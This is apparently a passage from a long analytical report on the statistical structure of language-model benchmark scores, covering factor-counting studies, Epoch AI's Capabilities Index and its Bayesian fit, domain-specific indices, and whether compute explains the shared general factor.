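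Twenty models would usually be enough to reject a single factor in a case as clear as this one. If the correlations were 0.75 within a subject and 0.675 between subjects, the standard test would need about 125 models to detect the second factor four times out of five. With 20 models, it would detect it about one time in six. Small tables can also produce impossible estimates, such as negative error variances. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which one of the method's main diagnostics worked properly with at least 200 test-takers and moderately complex statistical models. Few tables of frontier models have that many rows.

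### The early studies

Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023) found that three factors explained 82% of the variation across 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also settled on three dimensions. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

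The first three components total 97% partly because the first is so strong. If the eight benchmarks shared only one factor and loaded on it equally, a first component of 80% would leave about 3% for each of the others, and the first three would still total about 86%. The difference between 86% and 97% is therefore better evidence than the 97% itself that the second and third components contain real structure.

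Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied methods from human intelligence testing to language models. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. Scores on the twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45–0.50 for typical human ability tests.

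Ilić and Gignac had trouble settling on the number of factors. They first tried a general factor above four narrower abilities, but the model produced negative variances. Parallel analysis then indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. They cite research in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. A two-factor model also fitted poorly, and one test had a loading of 1.07, which they took as a sign of instability. They finally used a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and allowed the errors to correlate for three pairs of tests. This model fitted well, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. But they had adjusted the model to the same data they used to judge its fit, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would be on a new set of AI models.

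### The current studies

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, give the lowest count, which is one. They applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and it indicated a single factor. That factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

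This is good evidence for a strong general factor, but it does little to rule out a second one. Ten standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 10, so a factor that explains 75% leaves at most 2.5 for everything else. In random tables of this size, the second eigenvalue is about 1.3. If Haznitrama and colleagues used the usual version of parallel analysis, a second factor would have been retained only if it explained more than half of the remaining variance.

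Maimon and colleagues report eight factors, which they label as skills such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Neither criterion accounts for chance, which matters because 60 models is a small sample for 44 tasks. They tested the result's stability by removing a random 30% of the models, five times, and the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. That is reassuring, but each reduced table shares all its models with the full table, so this check is easier to pass than one that compares two separate halves of the models.

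Some of the eight factors are also much weaker than others. The one labelled social and ethical judgment has no task with a loading above 0.4. The long-document factor has many high loadings, but most of its tasks require generated answers. Maimon and colleagues used one language model to grade all the generation tasks in their table, so part of that factor may reflect how that model grades.

Hardy and colleagues ran the most demanding test of the scores' structure. They analyzed how more than 4,000 models answered individual questions on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using submissions up to March 2025. Fitting all the questions at once was impractical, so they repeatedly sampled questions and compared six structures on each sample.

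Hardy and colleagues report the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that fits no better than one in which nothing correlates. The usual standard for a good fit is 0.95. The median was 0.31 for six unrelated abilities, 0.70 for a single factor and 0.80 for a bifactor model, which has a general factor plus a separate, uncorrelated factor for each of the six benchmarks. Letting those six specific factors correlate raised the median to 0.86. None of the six structures met the standard, though five were within the conventional limit for another common index, the root mean square error of approximation. Hardy and colleagues argue that researchers calibrated such limits on much smaller samples.

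They prefer the bifactor model to the version with correlated specific factors, whose extra flexibility improved its fit to the correlations but made its predictions much worse. They tested how well each model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones in held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bifactor model scored 0.91, the single-factor model 0.87, and the version with correlated specific factors 0.58.

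In the bifactor model, the scores for the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean no measurement noise. Of the six specific factors, the one for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, had a reliability of 0.68, and the one for MATH had 0.62. The other four were below 0.3. The evidence from this leaderboard therefore supports a general factor and perhaps two other abilities that the benchmarks measure with some precision.

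Even this result needs caution, because the flexible structures often still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A good fit therefore does not prove that the benchmark labels describe real abilities. Many of the submissions are also fine-tunes or mergers of a few base models, which Hardy and colleagues adjust for in their later regressions but not in the comparison of structures.

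Sha and Zhao's figure of 1.7 dimensions comes from the six overall scores on the same leaderboard. They also analysed individual benchmarks question by question. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical coding tasks, had by far the highest effective dimensionality, about 29 across 153 models, but further checks supported far fewer dimensions. Only eight components were larger than chance would produce, judging by shuffled results, and the eighth exceeded that threshold by 3%. When they randomly split the models in half 50 times, the mean correlation between the halves' weights was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third onward. Sha and Zhao conclude that two or three dimensions are reliably reproducible, though the split-half results alone support one clearly and a second marginally.

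All these studies find a strong first dimension, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because several share a source of scores. Ilić and Gignac, Hardy and colleagues, and Sha and Zhao all took scores from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and Ruan and colleagues took some of theirs from an earlier version of it. Haznitrama and colleagues used Artificial Analysis, as Zhu did.

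### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Models | Tests | Basis for the count | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Share of variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Fit, after parallel analysis | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
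| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Fit and prediction | 1 general, 6 specific |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | Participation ratio | 1.7 |
| Sha and Zhao | 153 | 1,140 coding tasks | Shuffled results | 8 |

The choice of counting rule explains part of the spread. Sha and Zhao applied several rules to the SWE-bench Verified results of 134 AI agents on 500 software bugs. Parallel analysis gave 4 dimensions, the participation ratio gave 7.9, and Kaiser's rule gave 27.

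One of their results contradicts their description of the participation ratio as an upper bound on the number of dimensions. On BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, the ratio was 1.5, but parallel analysis found three factors. This can happen because the ratio weights each component by its size, so two small but real factors add very little to it.

The models in the table matter as much as the rule. When Sha and Zhao cut the BigCodeBench table from 153 models to ten, the effective dimensionality fell from 29 to 7. Some of this fall is arithmetic, because ten models can't differ in more than nine directions. For a table of random results with T tasks and N models, they give the approximate value

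**participation ratio of random results = TN / (T + N)**

The participation ratio comes out too low when it is estimated from few models. If 1,140 tasks were unrelated, their true participation ratio would be 1,140, but the expected estimate would be about 135 with 153 models and about 10 with ten models. The same bias affects small score tables. Four unrelated benchmarks have a true participation ratio of 4, but the expected estimate with ten models is only about 2.9.

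The count also depends on how strong the models are. Sha and Zhao ranked the 4,576 leaderboard models by overall score and analysed them 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 among fairly strong ones and 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the top models use more varied training approaches. Grouping models by overall score could also contribute, because models within each group then vary much less in general ability.

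The level of detail in the scores has a large effect on the number of dimensions, though not always in the same direction. MMLU-Pro has an effective dimensionality of 1.1 when the columns are its 14 subjects and 6.8 when they are its individual questions. Averaging many questions cancels most of what is specific to each one and leaves what they share. BFCL shows the opposite pattern, with the second component holding 26% of the variance among category scores and 5% among individual questions. Sha and Zhao warn that coarse scores can inflate the count up to fivefold, which fits BFCL but not MMLU-Pro.

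Pass/fail scoring usually raises the count because it discards information, which weakens correlations. Suppose the four benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 have normally distributed scores, and an analyst records only whether each model is above or below the median. The correlations fall to 0.49 and the participation ratio rises from 1.62 to 2.31, although the models have not changed. Sha and Zhao's figure for the six leaderboard scores rose from 1.7 to 2.65 when they counted every score above 30% as a pass, and to 2.96 with a cut-off of 40%. In simulations where they knew the true number of dimensions, the participation ratio of pass/fail results was 1.5 to 8 times too high.

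A standard correction is the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the continuous abilities behind two pass/fail results. It roughly halves Sha and Zhao's question-level figures, reducing the one for BigCodeBench from 29 to about 16. That is still twice the number of components that exceeded chance.

### Would broader tests raise the count?

Low counts may reflect the tests rather than the models. Most benchmarks in these studies are text-based tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, and several tables contain the same material more than once. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests consist of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among them correlate at 0.98–0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the lack of spatial tests may have inflated their general factor. But they also note that verbal tests for humans, which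 are similarly narrow, have a mean correlation of only 0.55–0.60, so narrowness is unlikely to fully explain the mean correlation of 0.73 among their tests.

Covering more topics does not by itself add dimensions. Sha and Zhao drew 100 BigCodeBench tasks that use a single programming library and found an effective dimensionality of about 18. Drawing 100 tasks from seven libraries gave about 19. When they chose the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure, the dimensionality fell to about 10. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, which range from physics to the humanities, also behave almost like a single dimension.

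Changing the task has more effect. Dropping IFEval from the leaderboard's six benchmarks changes the effective dimensionality by 0.30, while dropping MMLU-Pro, which largely duplicates BBH, changes it by less than 0.02. Hardy and colleagues likewise found a relatively reliable IFEval factor, although both results come from the same leaderboard. In a different set of benchmarks, Epoch AI also found a second component beyond general capability.

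The Danish tests show that one strong factor within each of two benchmark sets does not guarantee that the sets measure the same thing. Holm and colleagues' eight tasks include citizenship questions, news summaries and replies to requests for advice on social media. Parallel analysis found one factor among them, but the overall Danish score correlated at only about 0.5 with two English-language leaderboards. The Danish tests shared just 12 models with one leaderboard and 15 with the other, so the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to 0.8.

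Haznitrama and colleagues tested the objection more directly by adapting three psychological tests for AI models. One uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. Accuracy on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but they tested only ten models, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The average across all three psychological tests correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86. The picture puzzles may measure a separate ability, but finding out would require testing many more models.

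The objection is therefore partly right. Adding tests on more academic subjects or programming libraries would probably not raise the count much, but tests with images, other languages or precise instructions might. Even when the count is low, models can differ in real ways outside the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, about a third of the variance lies outside that factor, but the median test has a reliability of 0.97, so most of that third must come from real differences between models rather than luck.

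A large set of benchmarks can almost completely hide a separate ability that only one of them measures. Twenty benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 have a participation ratio of 1.94, and adding a twenty-first that is unrelated to the rest raises it only to 2.13. Parallel analysis would normally still find one factor. Factor analysis would put the new ability into that benchmark's error term, because it can detect a factor only when at least two benchmarks share it. An analyst concerned about a particular ability should therefore check how strongly the benchmark for that ability loads on the common factor. If the loading is low, running the same models on a second set of questions of the same kind can show whether the benchmark measures something separate or is just noisy.

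## Combining scores into one index, and checking what it leaves out

If most of the differences between AI models lie along one dimension, a single number per model can replace much of the score table. The best-known index of this kind is the ECI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The error bars on such an index depend on assumptions about how errors on different benchmarks are related. The scores that the index fails to predict are also evidence about whether models have separate abilities.

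### How the index places models on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The formula that connects them is

**expected score = logistic[slope × (capability − difficulty)]**

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

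The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them through shared tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model C scores 50% on a hard one, and model B takes both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. A's capability is then 0, and B's is logit(88%), or about 2. B's 12% on the hard test puts that test's difficulty about 2 units above B's capability, at about 4. C scored 50% on that test, so its capability is also about 4.

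Linking models this way also spreads errors. If B's developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy test, and it scored 95% instead of 88%, B's capability would be estimated at 2.9. The estimates of the hard test's difficulty and C's capability would both rise to 4.9, although C itself had not changed. Real fits have many linking models, which reduces such an error, but it still affects every model on the far side of the link.

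Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used no release dates or computing budgets, so they found the rise in capability over time without assuming it.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Expected scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

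### What the slope does

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
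| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For example, a model at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI. Multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.97, and the logistic of 0.97 is 72%.

A steep benchmark measures capability precisely over a narrow range. Near a score of 50%, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. An error of 5 percentage points in the score therefore shifts the capability estimate by about 1 ECI point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML. At ECI 170, ARC-AGI is useless for comparing models because its expected score is above 99%, while WeirdML's is still 88%.

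A benchmark also gives a less precise estimate of ECI as scores approach 100%. In the simple model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

### The Bayesian version

Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between expected and observed scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced this method with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of one best value. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page summarises Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry's report on the change and gives two reasons for it: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

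The published ECI is the mean of a model's plausible values, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

The fit also needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable each observed score is given the unknowns. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score μ from the logistic formula, and its spread is

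**standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √[μ(1 − μ)]**

Each benchmark has its own noise level, which equals the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. At an expected score of 90%, the standard deviation is 0.6 times as large. A benchmark that fits the single scale badly gets a high noise level, so it has less influence on the index.

### Related benchmarks count as separate evidence

Epoch AI gives each score its own beta distribution and includes no parameter that connects a model's scores on two benchmarks. The likelihood of the whole table is therefore the product of the individual scores' likelihoods. Once the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels are known, a surprisingly high score on one coding benchmark does not make a surprisingly high score on another more likely. Psychometricians call this assumption local independence.

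The Bayesian fit allows for uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty, which is an error shared by all the models tested on it. But the fit doesn't allow for a model doing better on a whole family of benchmarks than its capability implies, whether because of a favourable harness, test-targeted training or real strength in coding.

To see how this affects the intervals, suppose each benchmark alone estimates a model's capability with a standard error of 3 ECI points, and the index is a simple average of these estimates. The model has scores on ten benchmarks, six of them on coding. The errors of any two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.5, and all other errors are independent.

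| Benchmarks | Standard error if all errors were independent | Actual standard error | How often a nominal 90% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 6 on coding | 0.95 | 1.50 | 70% |
| 16, of which 12 on coding | 0.75 | 1.70 | 53% |

Adding six coding benchmarks makes the index less precise, even though it looks more precise. The real fit weights benchmarks unequally, according to their estimated noise levels, but this may not correct the problem. If a large block of similar benchmarks pulls the estimated capability towards itself, the scores in that block will fit well, so their estimated noise will be low and the block will gain still more weight.

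Epoch AI recognises part of this problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding information. They suggest fitting the index to answers on individual questions instead of overall scores, and note that users can choose their own benchmarks or weights. These measures address how much each benchmark counts, but the published specification of the Bayesian fit does not correct the intervals for shared errors.

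Question-level data wouldn't solve the problem alone, because a model that is unusually good at coding will beat expectations on many coding questions too. The fit also needs a term for the group:

**expected score = logistic[slope × (capability + group term − difficulty)]**

The group term is a model's own advantage or disadvantage on a group of benchmarks, such as coding. Ten coding benchmarks can then measure a model's coding ability precisely, but they can measure its general capability no more precisely than coding ability predicts it. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) applies a similar approach to individual questions, giving each model a separate capability in every domain and defining a general trait across them.

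Shared errors matter even more for comparisons between models. An error that raises two models' scores equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But if only one of the models is especially good at coding, that advantage remains in the difference, and the index will favour that model whenever coding benchmarks are over-represented.

### Perfect scores

Unlike the older fit, the beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%. Epoch AI therefore clips the scores first, raising any below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowering any above 99.9% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the index.

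A calculation with a single benchmark shows why. It uses ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior (its starting assumption) for a typical benchmark. If a perfect score is entered as 99%, the best-fitting capability is 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Entering it as 99.9% gives 21 points, and 99.99% gives 23. In practice, a model's other scores would reduce these shifts, but the value entered for a perfect score is arbitrary and can still affect the estimate.

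The choice between recording a perfect score as 99% or 99.9% would hardly have mattered under the older method. If the expected score is 95%, the recorded score differs from it by 4 points in the first case and 4.9 in the second. But the two recorded scores are far apart on the beta distribution's logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI guards against models with many extreme scores by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. But the index still uses all the scores of the models that qualify, and perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, whose positions matter most for forecasts.

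A perfect score is also stronger evidence of ability on a longer test. A model with a 90% chance of solving each question would get all 30 questions right about 4% of the time, but would almost never get 500 right. A beta-binomial likelihood, which uses the number of correct answers and the number of questions, would account for this and wouldn't need clipping.

### The index agrees with its own inputs

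The median correlation of 0.90 that Epoch AI reports between the ECI and its own benchmarks is circular, and a short formula shows how much of it follows from the correlations already known. If k benchmarks all correlate at r, each one correlates with their average at

**√{[1 + (k − 1)r] / k}**

Fifteen unrelated benchmarks would each correlate with their own average at 0.26. If every pair of them correlated at 0.73, Epoch AI's median, each would correlate with the average at 0.86. The observed 0.90 therefore adds almost no information beyond the 0.73. The lowest correlation with the index, 0.46, is more informative because it means that at least one benchmark agrees poorly with an index it helped to determine.

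A fairer check compares the index with a measure that isn't one of its inputs. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both measures and keeping the rest for validation. Capability explained 85% of the variance in log time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models. So the index predicts time horizon better than most single benchmarks do. But capability and time horizon both rise with release date, so some of the 85% would appear even if they had nothing else in common.

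### What the index gets wrong

A residual is a model's actual score minus the score predicted from its capability. If local independence held, the residuals would look like random noise. Any pattern in them, such as one developer's models scoring higher than predicted on every coding test, is evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

Ho and colleagues found such patterns in two benchmarks. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things.

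Epoch AI's essay on the general factor looked for patterns across benchmarks with a principal component analysis. The first component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that matter most to it all had positive weights between 0.19 and 0.30. These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
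| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is therefore good at agentic tasks, in which it acts over many steps, relative to its performance on vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's author called the component "Claudiness".

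The statistical evidence for this component is borderline, because it was only about as large as the second component in random data of the same shape. This result may understate the evidence, since the usual parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is strong, as the previous section explained.

The treatment of missing scores could have the opposite effect. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It merged the reasoning settings of each model by taking the best scores, then filled each gap using the five most similar models. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so filling gaps this way can make the family look more uniform than it is. The random tables would show how much structure this step creates only if they had the same gaps, filled in the same way.

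The names of the models are better evidence than the significance test that the component isn't pure noise. The analysis didn't use the developers' names, yet the five most and five least Claude-like models separate cleanly by developer, which would be surprising if the component were noise. Near-duplicates weaken this argument somewhat, because the ten models aren't ten independent cases. Three of the five least Claude-like models are GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o, and two of the five most Claude-like are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

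### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Later models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI). Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index uses the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit to find the capability that best matches a model's scores in that domain alone. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

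Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models' software scores exceeded their general ECI in most generations. Their shortfall in math may be narrowing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within a point of their general ECI.

In September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian fit, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166, a Math-ECI of 170 and a SWE-ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164 and a SWE-ECI of 167, so Astra was 2 points ahead overall but 3 points behind on software. Near a score of 50%, a 3-point gap corresponds to about 16 percentage points on a benchmark where scores rise as steeply with ECI as on ARC-AGI, and about 6 on one where they rise as slowly as on WeirdML. Someone choosing a coding model by the general index could easily pick the wrong one.

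For its domain scores, Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks per domain and computes the intervals partly by resampling a model's benchmarks with replacement. With two benchmarks, half of the resamples contain the same benchmark twice. Resampling also can't reveal an error that both benchmarks share, because every resample contains it.

These scores also cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than software, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can show that one model or family is unusually strong in a domain compared with other models.

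### Indices with several axes

The limits of a single capability number become much clearer when people are included on the scale. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, and many AI models do the opposite, so no single number can rank people and these models correctly on both benchmarks.

One 2026 extension of the ECI has four axes, named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. In its results, the best models score above every human group on the scientific axis but below the experts on fluid intelligence.

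The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But the table included people as well as models, and some of the improvement probably comes from differences between people and AI, so the better predictions don't show that models differ from one another in four ways.

The data were also too sparse to determine the axes. Only 6% of the combinations had scores, and repeated runs found different axes until the makers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption also weakens the four curves as evidence of progress, because it builds some of the rise into them.

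The legacy axis shows how missing scores can shape an index. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024, so the positions of newer models on it come mainly from the assumptions. A human lead on this axis is therefore not evidence of how people compare with current models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer found that as the mean correlation between four benchmarks fell over three periods, the first component's share fell too, from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after that. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The last period has only four models and includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

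The 64% is very weak evidence, because a table of four models has a large first component whatever the benchmarks measure. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relation, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that large more often. Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor in this period.

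A comparison of five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, has seven models in each of the first two periods, and the share fell from 92% to 77% between them. This is firmer evidence, but seven models are still few. The two shares correspond to mean correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between two groups of seven would be less than one standard error. Reasoning models can't have caused the fall, because it came before they arrived.

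Saturation could also explain some of the fall in correlations. As models approach the maximum score on GSM8K or HumanEval, the remaining differences between their scores depend more on luck and faulty questions, which lowers the correlations even if the models have not become more specialised.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer reads the negative values as trade-offs between skills, but subtracting the first component makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If the remaining scores have the same variance on every benchmark, the mean correlation among k benchmarks is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

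The pairs that stayed positively correlated after the subtraction are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. The same pairs stood out when Krakauer removed the time trend instead, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. These results support two loose groups of benchmarks, but not a trade-off between them.

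The same caution applies to the domain scores, because Claude's shortfall in mathematics is relative to its own general ECI, which a high software score raises. A model can get better at mathematics and still fall below its general index in that domain.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI suggests that the general factor could reflect either a single underlying ability (the deep world) or many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time (the contingent world).

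Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined every score, a developer couldn't produce that profile.

But this argument only excludes the extreme version of the deep world, because a strong general ability with some specialised training would produce the same residuals. The residuals are also modest. Epoch AI reports that the ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the 3-point gap between Fable 5.1's software score and its lower general index is less than three months of progress.

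Small residuals aren't evidence for the deep world either. All the leading developers want models that are good at both mathematics and software. If they spend similar amounts on each, their models will have similar profiles even when the two skills have nothing in common.

Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence for the contingent world, because developers would have less need for such data if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. This evidence is still indirect, since specialised training might also improve other skills. In the past, training on a single task has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

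A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual task that no developer has trained for. In the deep world, models' scores on it should follow their ECI from the start. In the contingent world, the scores should have little relation to the ECI at first, then rise for each developer that begins to train for the task. The comparison wouldn't be circular, because the new benchmark isn't an input to the index.

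Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. And benchmarks where the top models do badly attract more attention, so the well-known examples of unusual tests are a biased sample.

The test should also use models of similar age, because models released years apart would probably show a correlation in either world. If the true correlation were 0.7, the test would need about 21 models to have an 80% chance of ruling out a correlation of 0.2. Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to the right kind of test when they gave picture puzzles to ten models, but with so few models the result is compatible with both worlds.

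## Testing whether compute and training methods explain the shared factor

A general factor describes how scores move together, but it doesn't identify the cause. More computing power, better algorithms, or training on more kinds of work could each have produced the same factor. The cause matters to anyone relying on the curves, because a rise driven by buying chips will end when the buying does, while one driven by new methods depends on further discoveries.

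The shared factor has four main candidate explanations. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to teach a model to predict text. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same compute. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Broader training data covers more fields, languages and kinds of task.

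Each candidate should leave a different trace. If better algorithms are responsible, newer models should beat older ones that had equal compute. If reinforcement learning is responsible, scores should differ between models that were equally good at predicting text before it began. New data should mainly help in the fields it covers, unless developers add data in every field at once. The candidates also overlap, since reinforcement learning uses compute too. (Contamination can raise many scores together as well, but it needs different tests.)

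### Partial correlation with compute

The standard test works like detrending, with the logarithm of compute in place of release date. The analyst removes what compute predicts from each benchmark's scores and correlates what is left, which gives the partial correlation. If r is the correlation between the benchmarks, and p and q are their correlations with log compute, then

**partial correlation = (r − pq) / √[(1 − p²)(1 − q²)]**

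This is the earlier detrending formula rearranged. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and both have the same correlation with log compute.

| Correlation with log compute | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.84 | about 0 |

In the last row, compute accounts for everything the two benchmarks share. In the first, it accounts for very little.

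A partial correlation between these extremes is hard to interpret. Suppose compute is the only factor the two benchmarks share, but the analyst's estimates of it correlate at 0.9 with the true figures. Each benchmark's correlation with estimated compute is then 0.84 × 0.9, or 0.75, and the partial correlation is 0.31. The analyst could wrongly conclude that the benchmarks also share something besides compute.

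Now suppose that compute has no effect and better algorithms are the only shared cause. Developers with better algorithms also tend to have more compute, so the two correlate at 0.9. The arithmetic is the same, and the partial correlation is again 0.31. The test therefore can't distinguish a sole cause that the analyst measured badly from a variable that has no effect but grew alongside the real cause.

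Adding algorithms, release date or training method to the regression helps only if these vary separately from compute. If compute and release date correlate at 0.95, the standard error of compute's estimated effect is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Models that differ in only one input are much more informative.

### What size and compute explain among open models

Model families come close to this, because a developer usually trains several sizes with the same methods and similar data. Ruan and colleagues estimated each open model's compute as 6 × parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) × training tokens (words or fragments of words), then compared this estimate with the first principal component of the benchmark scores. Within each family, the component rose linearly with log compute, which explained more than 90% of its variance.

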